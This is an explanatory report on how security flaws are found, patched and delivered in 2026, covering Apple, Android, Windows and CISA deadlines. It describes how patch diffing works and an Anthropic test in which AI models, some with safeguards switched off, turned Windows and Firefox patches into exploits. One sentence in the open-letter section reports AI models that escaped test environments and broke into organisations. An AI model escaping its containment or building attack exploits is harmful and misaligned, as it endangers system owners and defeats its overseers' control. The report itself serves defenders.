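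Bynario has seven employees. It sent Apple eight reports in 2025, and Apple fixed one of the reported flaws that November, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws in three weeks, about a hundred times the weekly rate at which it sent reports in 2025, although some of the 50 may have turned out not to be real. Bynario had filed five reports in 2026 when it reached Apple's limit. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, says instead that the limit blocked those five.

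One of the delayed reports reportedly concerned CVE-2026-43760, another flaw in Screen Sharing. It let someone who had already logged in with an old type of password read protected files and then take full control of the Mac. Sims puts its black-market value at up to $200,000. The attack did not corrupt memory, so Memory Integrity Enforcement, Apple's protection against memory attacks, would not have stopped it. In its notice, Apple described the effect only as "An app may be able to access user-sensitive data".

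The delay to this report was probably short. The cap began in June, and Apple fixed the flaw on 27 July, about a week before the story came out. Calif's timeline also puts Bynario's report before the fix. Apple credits two other finders, so it could have been working on a repair while Bynario waited. The cap probably delayed the rest of the 50 more. Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, also received the credit for finding the flaw behind the emergency update of 6 August, but Calif gives no date for that report, so the cap's effect on it is unknown.

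Apple said it had changed the limit because of the growing volume of AI-generated reports across the industry, and that researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time". That option is reasonable for a company that knows to ask, but Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings only after a newspaper asked about the case.

Apple relies mainly on people to check reports of security flaws, though it also uses AI to sort them. Digital Trends describes this checking as reproducing the behaviour, confirming the conditions an attack needs and deciding how urgent the fix is. A model can write a plausible report in minutes, but a false one may take an engineer hours to disprove. At cURL, the file-transfer tool, the share of reports that described real flaws fell from over 15% to under 5% by 2025, according to Sims. Reviewers there went from reading fewer than seven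 reports for each real flaw, on average, to reading more than 20.

A cap on reports protects reviewers' time, but it counts a working exploit and an imaginary flaw as one report each. If the limit were five and Bynario could file five more after each 30-day wait, it would need about nine months to report 50 flaws, and other people with the same tools could find them in the meantime. The rule hurts careful finders with many real flaws the most, but it doesn't stop someone from filing three invented ones.

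eSecurity Planet suggests a faster route for researchers who can reproduce a flaw or have a good record, as GitHub does when it uses past reports to decide who gets access to its own programme. A record alone would have done little for Bynario, which had eight earlier reports and one known fix. A working exploit would have helped much more. Apple already makes such an exception for people it has paused, and still processes their reports if they capture a Target Flag or include a complete demonstration on a simulated device. Extending that exception to the cap would let the best-proven reports through at once, though flaws with no flag would often still have to wait for an engineer.

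## How Android fixes reach phones

Android fixes take a longer route than Apple's. A fix may start with the Linux kernel's developers, a chip maker or a component supplier. Google then adds it to Android, the phone maker adapts it to each model, and in some countries a mobile carrier has to approve the update before the owner gets it. Any of these steps can delay the fix, and the owner usually can't tell which one did.

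### The Android Security Bulletin

Google checks reports and writes fixes for Android's own code, but it can't send most of them to phones, because only the phone makers can update their own versions of Android. If Google published each fix as soon as it was ready, attackers could study it while the makers were still testing it. Since August 2015 Google has therefore grouped fixes into the Android Security Bulletin, usually published on the first Monday of the month. Phone and chip makers have traditionally received a private version about 30 days earlier, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025).

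Each bulletin has two patch levels, dated the first and the fifth of the month, so that phone makers can work in stages. The first level covers Android's own code, and the second adds fixes for the kernel and chip makers' components, according to Clubic's *Android : Google corrige 216 failles de sécurité, dont 23 vulnérabilités critiques* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Android's September 2026 Updates Patch 180 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the first level fixed 95 flaws that month and the second another 85. A phone with the 1 September patch level could therefore still have unfixed kernel flaws. It would not have all 85 second-level flaws, because no phone contains parts from every chip maker.

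Android's March 2026 security bulletin listed 129 flaws. Chip makers and other hardware suppliers accounted for 50 of them, including 20 from MediaTek and 14 from Qualcomm, according to the lists in Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026). One Qualcomm flaw affected 234 kinds of chip. CyberScoop's *Google addresses actively exploited Qualcomm zero-day* reports that Google told Qualcomm about it on 18 December, 74 days before the bulletin came out. By then there were signs that attackers were using it against selected targets, and phone makers still had to deliver the fix.

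On phones with Android 10 or later, Google can update some components through Google Play, its app store, without the phone maker. One critical flaw in the March bulletin could have let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner. It was in a media component that Google can update this way, so eligible phones could get the fix without waiting for their makers. Google generally can't use this method to update drivers and components from outside suppliers.

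### Dolby's audio decoder

Google Project Zero (2026) measured the delays in fixing a flaw in audio software that Dolby supplies to most phone makers. Google's messaging app transcribes incoming audio before the phone's owner opens the message, so an attacker could reach the flaw by sending an audio message.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
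| 18 September | The first fixes reach ChromeOS, Google's laptop system | 84 |
| 8 October | Google's Pixel team receives the fix from Dolby | 104 |
| 15 October | Project Zero publishes the flaw | 111 |
| 12 November | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to patch it | 139 |
| 5 January 2026 | Google patches its Pixel phones | 193 |

The Pixel team waited 104 days for a fix and then took another 89 days to deliver it. The flaw was public for 82 days before Pixels were protected from it. Android Authority's *Google releases January Android Security Bulletin* (2026) says Pixels got the fix in December, but Project Zero's exploit still worked on phones with the December patches.

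Low severity ratings probably caused some of the delay. Dolby's notice suggested that the flaw was dangerous mainly in combination with others, and Android rated it Moderate because the audio decoder runs with restricted permissions. Samsung rated it Critical. Project Zero used a second flaw, in a Pixel 9 driver called BigWave, to get from the decoder to the kernel. Android initially rated this flaw Moderate too, apparently because an ordinary app could not reach the driver directly. Each flaw seemed less serious because an attacker would need another one, but together they gave full control of the phone.

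Android has since told Project Zero that it will rate flaws like Dolby's as Critical. It is unclear how broadly this rule applies. In December 2026 Google fixed a flaw in Android's video playback that could let an attacker run code, and CISA scored it 9.8 out of 10. Google rated it only High, according to Infobae's *Google corrige 314 fallas de seguridad en Android y Chrome* (2026). Google's criteria differ from CISA's, and the flaw may have been harder for attackers to reach than Dolby's.

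Apple's devices use the same Dolby software, but Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on them. Apple's copy includes an automatic check that stops the program from writing outside its own memory. Project Zero recommended that Dolby provide such checks on every platform. The checks would have protected Android phones even before the patch arrived.

### The Pixel 10's video driver

To repeat the attack on the Pixel 10, Project Zero made only small changes to the Dolby part, but it needed another way into the kernel because the phone has no BigWave driver. Google Project Zero (2026) says that two researchers found one after spending two hours reading a new video driver, apparently by the same developers as BigWave. The driver did not limit how much memory a program could ask to access, which exposed the whole kernel.

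| Flaw | Android's first rating | Days from report to fix on Pixels | Days public before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby audio decoder | Moderate | 193 | 82 |
| BigWave driver, Pixel 9 | Moderate | 200 | 109 |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | High | 71 | 0 |

Android rated the Pixel 10 flaw High from the start. The researcher who reported it said it was the first of their driver flaws that Android had fixed within 90 days. That is encouraging, but it is one fix, and Google made both the phone and the operating system. The process has more steps for a phone maker that has to wait for Google and a chip company.

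The researcher was less happy with the code, having hoped after the BigWave report that the developers would check their other drivers for obvious mistakes. Five months later, the researcher found an "instantly noticeable" flaw in the new driver. Google's threat researchers have caught attackers using 16 Android driver flaws since 2023. Project Zero suggests rewriting the worst drivers in safer languages such as Rust, and making drivers easier to update separately from the rest of the system.

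The Pixel 10 fix came out in February 2026, when the main Android bulletin listed no flaws. Samsung also released several patches that month, according to heise's *Patchday Android*. A phone may therefore have patches to install even when the bulletin is empty.

### Urgent fixes monthly, the rest quarterly

Android security bulletins can be empty because Google changed the schedule in July 2025. Full bulletins now come out in March, June, September and December. In the other months Google lists only urgent flaws, such as those that attackers are already using, according to Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025). The first bulletin under the new schedule was empty, the second listed six flaws and the third, in September 2025, listed 119.

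The change was meant to help phone makers. Many had promised to update their cheaper phones only every two or three months, and some struggled to test a full set of fixes every month. With fewer fixes in most months, they can concentrate on the urgent ones and prepare one large update each quarter. Makers may also release fixes before the bulletin lists them.

Phone makers now get several months' notice of most fixes instead of one month's. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused operating system based on Android, says the notice is about three months and that it would prefer three days. Android Authority points out that tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can read the private bulletin. It calls a leak to attackers hypothetical, while GrapheneOS says leaks are already happening.

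The schedule can also keep a finished fix off phones for months. GrapheneOS says Google finalised the December 2025 fixes on 25 September. If Google finished a fix for a less urgent flaw the next day, the fix would miss that batch and normally wait 157 days, until the bulletin of 2 March 2026. Under the old monthly system, a finished fix typically waited one to two months.

GrapheneOS also shows how weak the secrecy is. It released the December fixes on the day they became final, more than two months before the bulletin. Google allows this if the release contains only compiled programs, not source code. Anyone could compare that release with the previous one to look for the changes, and GrapheneOS says members of its community have worked out fixes this way. Its users were safer, but owners of other phones had to wait for the fixes while evidence of the flaws was available to download.

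GrapheneOS would solve this by shortening the secrecy period for everyone. That would work well for its own users and for makers that can build an update in days. But a maker that needs two months to test an update would leave its customers exposed to a public flaw for most of that time. Long notice is useful only if makers act on it, and GrapheneOS says that only Pixels and Samsung's most expensive phones get any fixes early.

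### Larger bulletins in 2026

Google's bulletins grew in the second half of 2026, but much less than Microsoft's. The table's October figure comes from Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the November figure comes from Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026).

| Bulletin in 2026 | Type under the schedule | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
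| February | Urgent only | 0 |
| March | Full | 129 |
| June | Full | 124 |
| July | Urgent only | 0 |
| August | Urgent only | 0 |
| September | Full | 180 |
| October | Urgent only | 25 |
| November | Urgent only | 216 |
| December | Full | 85 |

Under the schedule, November should have had only urgent fixes, but it had the largest total in the table, and Google reported no attacks using any of the flaws. Google may have moved the full set of fixes forward to match the large quarterly update of Android 17 that it began sending to Pixels on 10 November, or it may have started to treat many more flaws as urgent. Either way, a phone maker that had planned its next big update for December had to either change its plans or leave 216 published flaws open for another month.

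The totals probably undercount the flaws that people and AI are finding. The bulletins leave out flaws that Google rates Moderate or Low. GrapheneOS says they also leave out most Linux kernel flaws, and that Google now finds the vast majority of Android flaws itself, largely with AI, and is "completely overwhelmed" by them.

In September 2026 Google announced a faster update schedule, but only for its Chrome browser. Since 8 September, Google has released a new main version of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four, on computers and phones, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome will now ship security updates every two weeks* (2026). Google said that AI tools and outside reports were producing more patches, and that a shorter cycle reduced the time between a fix appearing in Chrome's public code and reaching users. The same reasoning applies to Android, but Google doesn't control how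 Android updates are delivered as it does with Chrome.

### Phones that no longer get fixes

In November 2026, 43.6% of active Android devices ran Android 13 or older, which Google no longer fixes. Cybernews puts the number of Android users at nearly four billion, so this is probably well over 1.5 billion phones and tablets. Google ended support for Android 13 in early March (Arntz, 2026, *Google issues Android security updates*). A year earlier, about four in ten devices ran Android 12 or earlier. The unsupported share stays high even as people replace their phones, because Google ends support for another version each year.

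How long and how often phones get updates varies a lot between makers, and even between one maker's phones. Google launched the Pixel 6 in 2021 and stopped updating it in November 2026. It promises seven years of updates for the Pixel 8 and later models, and Samsung promises the same for the Galaxy S24 and later. These promises are too recent for anyone to know whether the companies will keep them. Samsung has already moved the Galaxy S22 and several cheaper A models to quarterly updates. A budget phone from a smaller maker may stop getting updates much sooner, even if Google still supports its version of Android.

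Some supported phones may be getting fewer fixes than their owners think. In 2026 GrapheneOS said Google had told phone makers that it would greatly reduce fixes for older versions. In those versions, Google would fix flaws found by its own staff only if they were critical and an imminent danger, and then only in Android 16 and 17. Serious flaws reported by outsiders would still get fixes back to Android 14. CyberInsider found nothing about the change in Google's public documentation, and Google had not answered its questions.

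GrapheneOS has an interest in this claim, since it recommends itself or an iPhone to anyone who wants basic security. If the claim is right, a phone with Android 14 could show the latest patch date and still lack many fixes, because the date only confirms that the phone has the fixes Google issued for that version. The policy would also treat two equally dangerous flaws differently depending on who found them. As Google's own AI tools find more flaws, more of them would remain unfixed on older phones.

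### What AI-found kernel flaws mean for these phones

Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* linked OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits to billions of Android devices. Most of the exploits probably would not work on a phone unchanged, because OpenAI's agents attacked a standard desktop system. Android keeps apps away from much of the kernel, and many phones leave out the code for hardware they don't have. But if even one in 50 of the flaws were usable on phones, that would be 19, more than the 16 driver flaws Google has caught attackers using since 2023.

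Android phones can get a kernel fix long after it becomes public. Android's March 2026 security bulletin included a critical flaw in the kernel code that manages stored files, and the flaw's CVE number was from 2024. Kernel flaws normally get CVE numbers after they are fixed, so the fix had probably been public for at least 14 months. Phones that had stopped getting updates by March will probably never get it.

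Old phones also tend to have the remote flaws that an attacker can use to gain initial access. The worst flaw in the November 2026 bulletin was in code that makes previews of videos and photos, and it could let an attacker run programs without any action by the owner. Part of that code dates from 2017. Google did not say whether versions before Android 14 have the flaw, but if they do, phones running them won't get the fix.

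Differences between phones offer some protection. Project Zero had to find a new driver flaw to move its attack from the Pixel 9 to the Pixel 10, even though Google made both. But a flaw in the shared part of the Linux kernel can affect many makers' phones, so an attacker has less to redo for each model. AI agents that can adapt an exploit from one version to another would reduce that work further, making old and cheap phones more attractive targets.

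Owners of unsupported phones can still reduce the risk. Google Play updates may continue to repair some components, and Arntz advises against installing apps from outside the official store unless absolutely necessary. Neither repairs the kernel, so the only complete fix is usually a newer phone, which many owners of old phones can't easily afford.

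## Attacks in the gap between a patch and its installation

Phones that no longer get fixes stay vulnerable to every flaw that Google repairs on newer ones. A supported phone or computer is vulnerable in the same way from the day a patch comes out until its owner installs it. Attackers can study the patch during that time, and AI has made that work much quicker.

### What a patch gives away

A patch replaces faulty code with repaired code, so anyone who has both versions can compare them to find the flaw, a technique called patch diffing. Most of an operating system stays the same from one update to the next, which leaves relatively little code to examine. If the new version of a program checks the length of a name before copying it and the old version doesn't, the comparison shows that a long name breaks the old one. The vendor's notice narrows the search further. Microsoft publishes the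 kind of flaw and its severity on release day because administrators need to know how urgent the update is, and attackers can read the same page.

Vendors can do little to stop attackers from using a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can word their notices vaguely, as Apple does, but the changed code still has to reach the customer's machine. Calif's AI agent built its Mac exploits by comparing that code with the earlier version.

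With open-source software, attackers can often start work before a patch is released, because the repaired code is already in a public archive. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median wait of 19 days between the public fix and its release, across 18 security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

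Turning a comparison of patched and unpatched code into an exploit used to take weeks of work by scarce experts. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, an incident-response company now owned by Google, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues also cite Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, for which a public exploit appeared after about two weeks.

Mynavi News' *MicrosoftがWindows更新は「2日以内」を推奨、AIで攻撃が高速化* (2026) explains that this delay let companies hold updates back for a while in case they were faulty. The companies were relying on attackers to need at least as long to exploit a flaw as they needed to install the patch.

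### Anthropic's test on Windows patches

Xiao and colleagues, of Anthropic's security research team, tested how much of that delay is left. They took 21 privilege escalation flaws in the Windows kernel that became public in January and February 2026, too late to appear in the models' training data. Each model got what an outsider could have on release day, including Microsoft's notice and the compiled files from before and after the patch, but no source code. It worked on a virtual machine with no internet access and had three attempts at each flaw.

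Claude Mythos Preview deliberately crashed the unpatched system to show that it had located 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200. It then turned eight of the flaws into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours, and OKdiario, going by the study's chart, puts the last one at 17.8 hours. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or just under $2,000 each.

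With their safeguards switched off, Anthropic's public models could crash Windows, but none produced a complete exploit for it. Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15 of the flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with 13 each. The results were similar in the Firefox test, where the models could read the source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from the 18 fixes and Opus 4.8 built two. Mythos Preview built its first in just under an hour, when the repaired browser would still have been 18 days from release. But the test covered only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' programs.

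To get the 17.8 hours, the researchers timed each flaw from the moment the agents started and counted the fastest of its three attempts. The figure excludes about two hours of automatic preparation, and someone who worked through the flaws one after another would need longer. But an attacker who wants only one exploit can stop at the first. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in one afternoon, but their results don't fully support this. They tested 21 flaws, about a sixth of the Windows flaws that Microsoft fixed in those two months, and 13 of the 21 did not yield a full exploit.

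Microsoft's exploitability ratings did not identify the flaws that Mythos Preview found hard. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those 14 and with five of the other seven. It also built a full exploit for one flaw rated "unlikely". The sample is small, and Microsoft is forecasting what attackers will do, not what they could do. Still, the Exploitability Index is a less reliable guide than it was when only people wrote exploits, and Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft may have to recalibrate it.

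The test covered one step of an attack. The researchers did not measure how long it takes to choose victims, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview, so an ordinary criminal could not have used it in June. That restriction is likely to matter less over time, because anyone can run an open-weight model, and Punto Informatico notes that Chinese open-weight models keep getting more powerful.

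### How long companies take to install a patch

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft published installation figures based on diagnostic data from August. A month before that, in July, it had advised businesses to wait less than three days before installing patches. In a sample of businesses, fewer than half of the devices had the patch after two weeks, and about a quarter still lacked it after four. Microsoft did not give the sample size or any figures for home computers, according to OKdiario.

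These two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how long the average device is open to attack. Let *u*(*t*) be the share of devices without the patch on day *t*, and let *a* be the day on which attackers have a working exploit. The average exposure over the first 28 days is then

$$E=\int_{a}^{28}u(t)\,dt$$

Suppose that installation rises linearly from 0% on release day to 50% on day 14, then linearly to 75% on day 28. On average, 75% of devices lack the patch during the first two weeks, which gives 10.5 days of exposure per device. In the next two weeks the average is 37.5%, which adds 5.25 days. Subtracting the first 17.8 hours, when no exploit existed, reduces the total from 15.75 days to about 15 days out of 28.

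If all devices instead install the patch within three days, at an even rate, the average exposure is only 0.85 days, or about 20 hours. The table adds slower schedules of six days, about the longest that Microsoft's advice allows, and 11 days, when its Autopatch service used to force a restart.

| How devices install the patch | Average exposure if the exploit takes 17.8 hours | Average exposure if the exploit takes 14 days |
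|---|---|---|
| As in Microsoft's sample, first 28 days | 15.0 days | 5.3 days |
| Evenly over 11 days | 4.8 days | 0 |
| Evenly over 6 days | 2.3 days | 0 |
| Evenly over 3 days | 0.85 days | 0 |

When an exploit took two weeks, a company that finished installing the patch in 11 days was safe from attackers working from that patch, while a company like those in the sample was exposed for about five days. The faster exploit raises the second company's exposure to 15 days. An instant exploit would add less than a day to that, but faster installation could remove almost all of it.

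Microsoft said "fewer than half" and "about a quarter", so the true curve may lie slightly below the one used here. Installation is also unlikely to follow straight lines. If a company installs nothing for a week and then catches up to 50% by day 14, the average exposure rises to almost 17 days. Computers that have the patch but still need a restart add to the exposure. The estimate also assumes that attackers have an exploit for a flaw on the machine, but Anthropic's model built one for only eight of 21 flaws.

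The 28-day count leaves out the slowest machines. If the remaining quarter of devices installed the patch at the pace of the previous two weeks, the total would reach about 17 days. If half of those still unpatched installed it every two weeks, the total would be about 20. Some machines never get the patch. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that about 41% of Windows desktop web traffic in India came from Windows 10 in September. Indian users of that version get security fixes only if they join an extended programme that costs nearly 6,000 rupees for the first year, with the price doubling each year.

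An average also hides differences between machines. An attacker who has stolen an employee's password needs only one important unpatched computer, such as the server that manages logins, even if most laptops are up to date. Microsoft therefore advises companies to begin with systems that face the internet, login servers and the most valuable machines. It also suggests blocking devices without the required updates from company resources, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* (2026). Blocking them gives employees a reason to restart their laptops.

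### How many flaws attackers use

Very few published flaws lead to known attacks. According to Chris Goettl of Ivanti, quoted by Krebs on Security, vendors and researchers had registered about 95,000 CVEs in 2026 by November's Patch Tuesday, and CISA had added 217 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. That is about one for every 440 CVEs registered. Goettl put roughly four in ten of the exploited flaws in operating systems, browsers, server software and similar products, and 44% in remote management tools and network edge equipment.

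NDTV gives different figures, 283 exploited flaws from CISA and 84,000 published flaws. Different dates can't explain the discrepancy, because the source with fewer published flaws has more exploited ones. One of the counts may include old flaws that CISA added this year. By either count, fewer than four in 1,000 published flaws are known to be exploited. The share was about five in 1,000 in 2025, when CISA confirmed 245 exploited flaws among about 45,000. The number of published flaws has almost doubled, while the number known to be exploited has risen by about 15%.

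These figures support the view that AI has greatly increased the number of flaws found but not the number exploited. According to CyberScoop, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative wrote in September that the group had seen no matching spike in active exploits "yet". Google's count of zero-days, by Charrier and colleagues, stayed between 60 and 100 a year for several years up to 2025. In a November post, Microsoft warned that attackers could build an exploit from a patch within hours, but OKdiario found no mention in the post of a real attack that began with one of October's patches.

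Rapid7 (2026), by contrast, counted 146 newly published flaws of high or critical severity that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Google's count of zero-days rose by only 12 in the same period. The two companies count differently, but if both counts are roughly right, most of the rise came from flaws that attackers began to use after publication. That would mean N-day attacks were already increasing before models like Mythos Preview existed.

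These totals count flaws rather than victims, so WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers, would add only one entry. An attacker with one reliable way to take over a Windows machine does not need another until Microsoft fixes the flaw and the target installs the patch. The number of exploited flaws could therefore stay flat while break-ins rise, if each exploit comes sooner and keeps working on more machines.

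CISA also lists a flaw only after someone has found evidence of an attack, which can take months. Victims may not know how an intruder got in, and spies who quietly steal information leave less evidence than criminals who lock computers. The figures for autumn 2026 will probably rise as investigators finish their work. A flaw also needs a CVE number to appear on the list, so the worst of the Screen Sharing flaws that Apple fixed in July could not be listed even if attackers had used it, because it got no number.

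### What the figures on speed measure

Google's researchers measure the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the negative number to attacks now routinely starting before a patch exists.

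However, the average combines attacks that came before a patch with attacks that came after one. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is −7 days, although the owners of the second product had more than two weeks to protect themselves. A few long-hidden zero-days can pull the average far down. The figure also covers only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't measure how quickly a typical patch becomes an exploit. It stops at 2025, before the models in Anthropic's test were available.

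Patching promptly still helps after a zero-day attack, because other attackers usually follow the first. At least two groups used Microsoft's SharePoint flaws of July 2025 before the patches came out, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security. One financially motivated group used the flaws to install ransomware. Patching at once was too late to stop the first groups but probably in time to stop some of the others.

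Administrators can use lists of exploited flaws to decide what is urgent, and Ivanti recommends roughly that. It suggests fixing flaws under attack within three days, other priority flaws every two weeks and the rest about every three weeks or once a month. This keeps the workload manageable and fits the evidence that attackers use few flaws, but a flaw gets onto these lists only after attackers have used it against someone.

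### Why some administrators still wait

A faulty update can disable more computers than an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a file meant to help its software recognise new attacks. The software misread the file and crashed the machines. It ran inside the Windows kernel and loaded early in startup, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers but about 40 times as many as WannaCry infected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

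The outage is weaker evidence for waiting than it first appears. The file was neither a Windows update nor a repair for a flaw, and customers who had chosen to delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software still received it. The damage spread so far because CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once. If it had gone to only 1% of customers for the first hour or two, the crashes would have been obvious and the other 99% would have been spared. CrowdStrike promised afterwards to release such files in stages.

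Other faults take longer to notice. Microsoft's *August 11, 2026—KB5121000 (OS Build 28000.2704)* (2026) warns that Teams and the new version of Outlook might not start on computers with ARM processors after that month's updates. A company with such laptops could have lost its meetings and email until it found a remedy. In the same month, Microsoft measured how slowly businesses installed updates. ARM computers are a minority, so the fault can't explain much of that delay, but administrators remember this kind of trouble.

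Each extra day of waiting to install a patch is worth less than the last, because other users have already found some of its faults. Suppose that a patch has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost a company $100,000, and that each day half of the remaining faults come to light elsewhere. Waiting one day saves the company $5,000 on average, a second day saves $2,500 and a third $1,250. If each day without the patch also brings a one-in-2,500 chance of an attack that costs $5 million, the average loss is $2,000 a day, so the company should wait two days and then install. When attackers needed two weeks to build an exploit, most of that loss began only after two weeks, so the same company could wait until nearly all the faults had surfaced.

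Real companies don't know these numbers, which vary a great deal. The calculation also assumes that somebody else installs the update first. If every company waited two days, the update's faults would show up on everyone's machines on the third day, unless each company installed it in stages.

Even a short delay may be hard to achieve. When Schneier wrote in September that the window to patch had shrunk to "immediately", a reader, Frank Rietta, replied that a week would be very fast for the development teams he had worked with. Those teams build and maintain their own software, and may have to adapt it to each fix before installing the fix.

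### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies signed an open letter about the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity among the signatories, which also included Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The article links the letter to concern over AI models that had escaped test environments and broken into several organisations.

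In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories expect AI-assisted attacks to become far more common and sophisticated within months, and they call the time before that a limited "defenders' window". They ask every organisation to treat its defences as an emergency that takes priority over everything except critical operations. They say organisations should fix their most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work, using cheaper AI models for broad searches and the strongest ones for the hardest problems.

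The signatories want security companies to test defences continuously against the strongest AI models and to help operators of hospitals, water systems and similar services install protection. They ask governments to pay for defence where essential services lack money or staff, to share intelligence, and to "impose costs on attackers". They ask AI companies, several of which signed, to provide access to models, funding and training, and to make sure that people can trace an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.

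The requests include no dates or sums of money, and the companies did not commit to a deadline for releasing patches or a target for installing them. Several of the requests would also bring the signatories business, since they sell the AI models and security services they want hospitals and governments to use. Still, a water company with two technicians probably does need outside help, and it is unlikely to get it without public money.

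The signatories sensibly propose measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Microsoft's August sample provides one of the few published figures of this sort, and it covers only businesses. A monthly figure for hospitals or power companies would show whether anything had changed since the letter, but the letter doesn't require anyone to publish one.

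Some machines can't be patched faster. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial control systems, which often have fixed maintenance dates or software that only the manufacturer can change. The letter recommends "compensating controls" for systems that an operator can't patch without disrupting essential services. For a medical scanner, that can mean disconnecting it from the internet, limiting which computers can reach it and watching its traffic for anything unusual. The operator also has to check that these controls work, because the flaw remains.

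## What governments require of vendors, users and AI developers

The companies that signed the August letter asked everyone to hurry but set no deadlines, while some governments do set them. The United States sets deadlines for its own agencies to install fixes, the European Union sets them for vendors to report attacks, and China requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days of learning about them. In 2026 the US government also began to limit who could use the AI models that are best at finding flaws.

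### Deadlines for American agencies

Since 2021 CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA's original directive gave civilian federal agencies 14 days to fix most newly listed flaws. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

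On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that directive with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which sorts flaws by risk. It considers whether the public internet can reach the vulnerable machine, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains total or only partial control of the machine. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains how these factors set the deadline.

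| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Listed flaw that gives total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Unlisted flaw that gives total control, on an exposed machine, with an attack that can be automated | 3 days |
| Most other listed flaws, and some risky unlisted ones | 14 days |
| Lower risk, such as an automatable attack that gives partial control of an unexposed machine | 60 days |
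| None of the four risks | Next major upgrade |

Press accounts of the three-day rule differ. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* says the deadline applies to a flaw that meets all four criteria, while The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* says meeting three criteria is enough. Tenable's version is probably the most reliable, because Tenable went through the directive's table of all 16 combinations.

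Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026, but CISA had already shortened the time it allowed for some Windows flaws.

| Windows flaw | What an attacker gains | Severity | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update server, October 2025 | Remote code execution | 9.8 | Three weeks |
| Defender, April 2026 | Privilege escalation | 7.8 | Two weeks |
| Windows Shell, October 2026 | A way past the warning on downloaded files | 8.8 | Three days |

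TechRadar's *US Government orders patching of critical Windows Server security issue* (2025) and *CISA puts US government agencies on two-week deadline* (2026) give the deadlines for the two older flaws. According to Windows Forum's *CISA KEV Adds Exploited Windows MOTW Bypass and Ivanti Connect Secure Flaw* (2026), CISA listed the Windows Shell flaw on 13 October and gave agencies until 16 October to fix it. Attackers can exploit that flaw only if someone opens a malicious file or link. The update server flaw could be exploited without any such action, yet agencies had seven times as long to fix it.

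A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so for the worst flaws agencies must also look for signs of a break-in. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA's guidance gives them two hours from the listing to work out whether a flaw qualifies. They then save any evidence that would be lost when a machine shuts down, install the patch, and write a report within 72 hours.

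When CISA tried the new rules on the flaws at one large agency, only 1% had to be fixed within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This sorting saves less work on Windows than on programs that deliver each fix separately, because Windows updates are cumulative. An agency that installed October's update to fix the Shell flaw also got about 1,100 other Windows fixes, with at most three days to test them all.

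Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The list is also growing faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, about one a day, compared with 224 in 2025. Goettl and NDTV gave much lower counts, 217 and 283, though some of the gap may come from old flaws that CISA added this year. If KBY's count is right, attackers' use of flaws rose more in 2026 than the lower counts implied.

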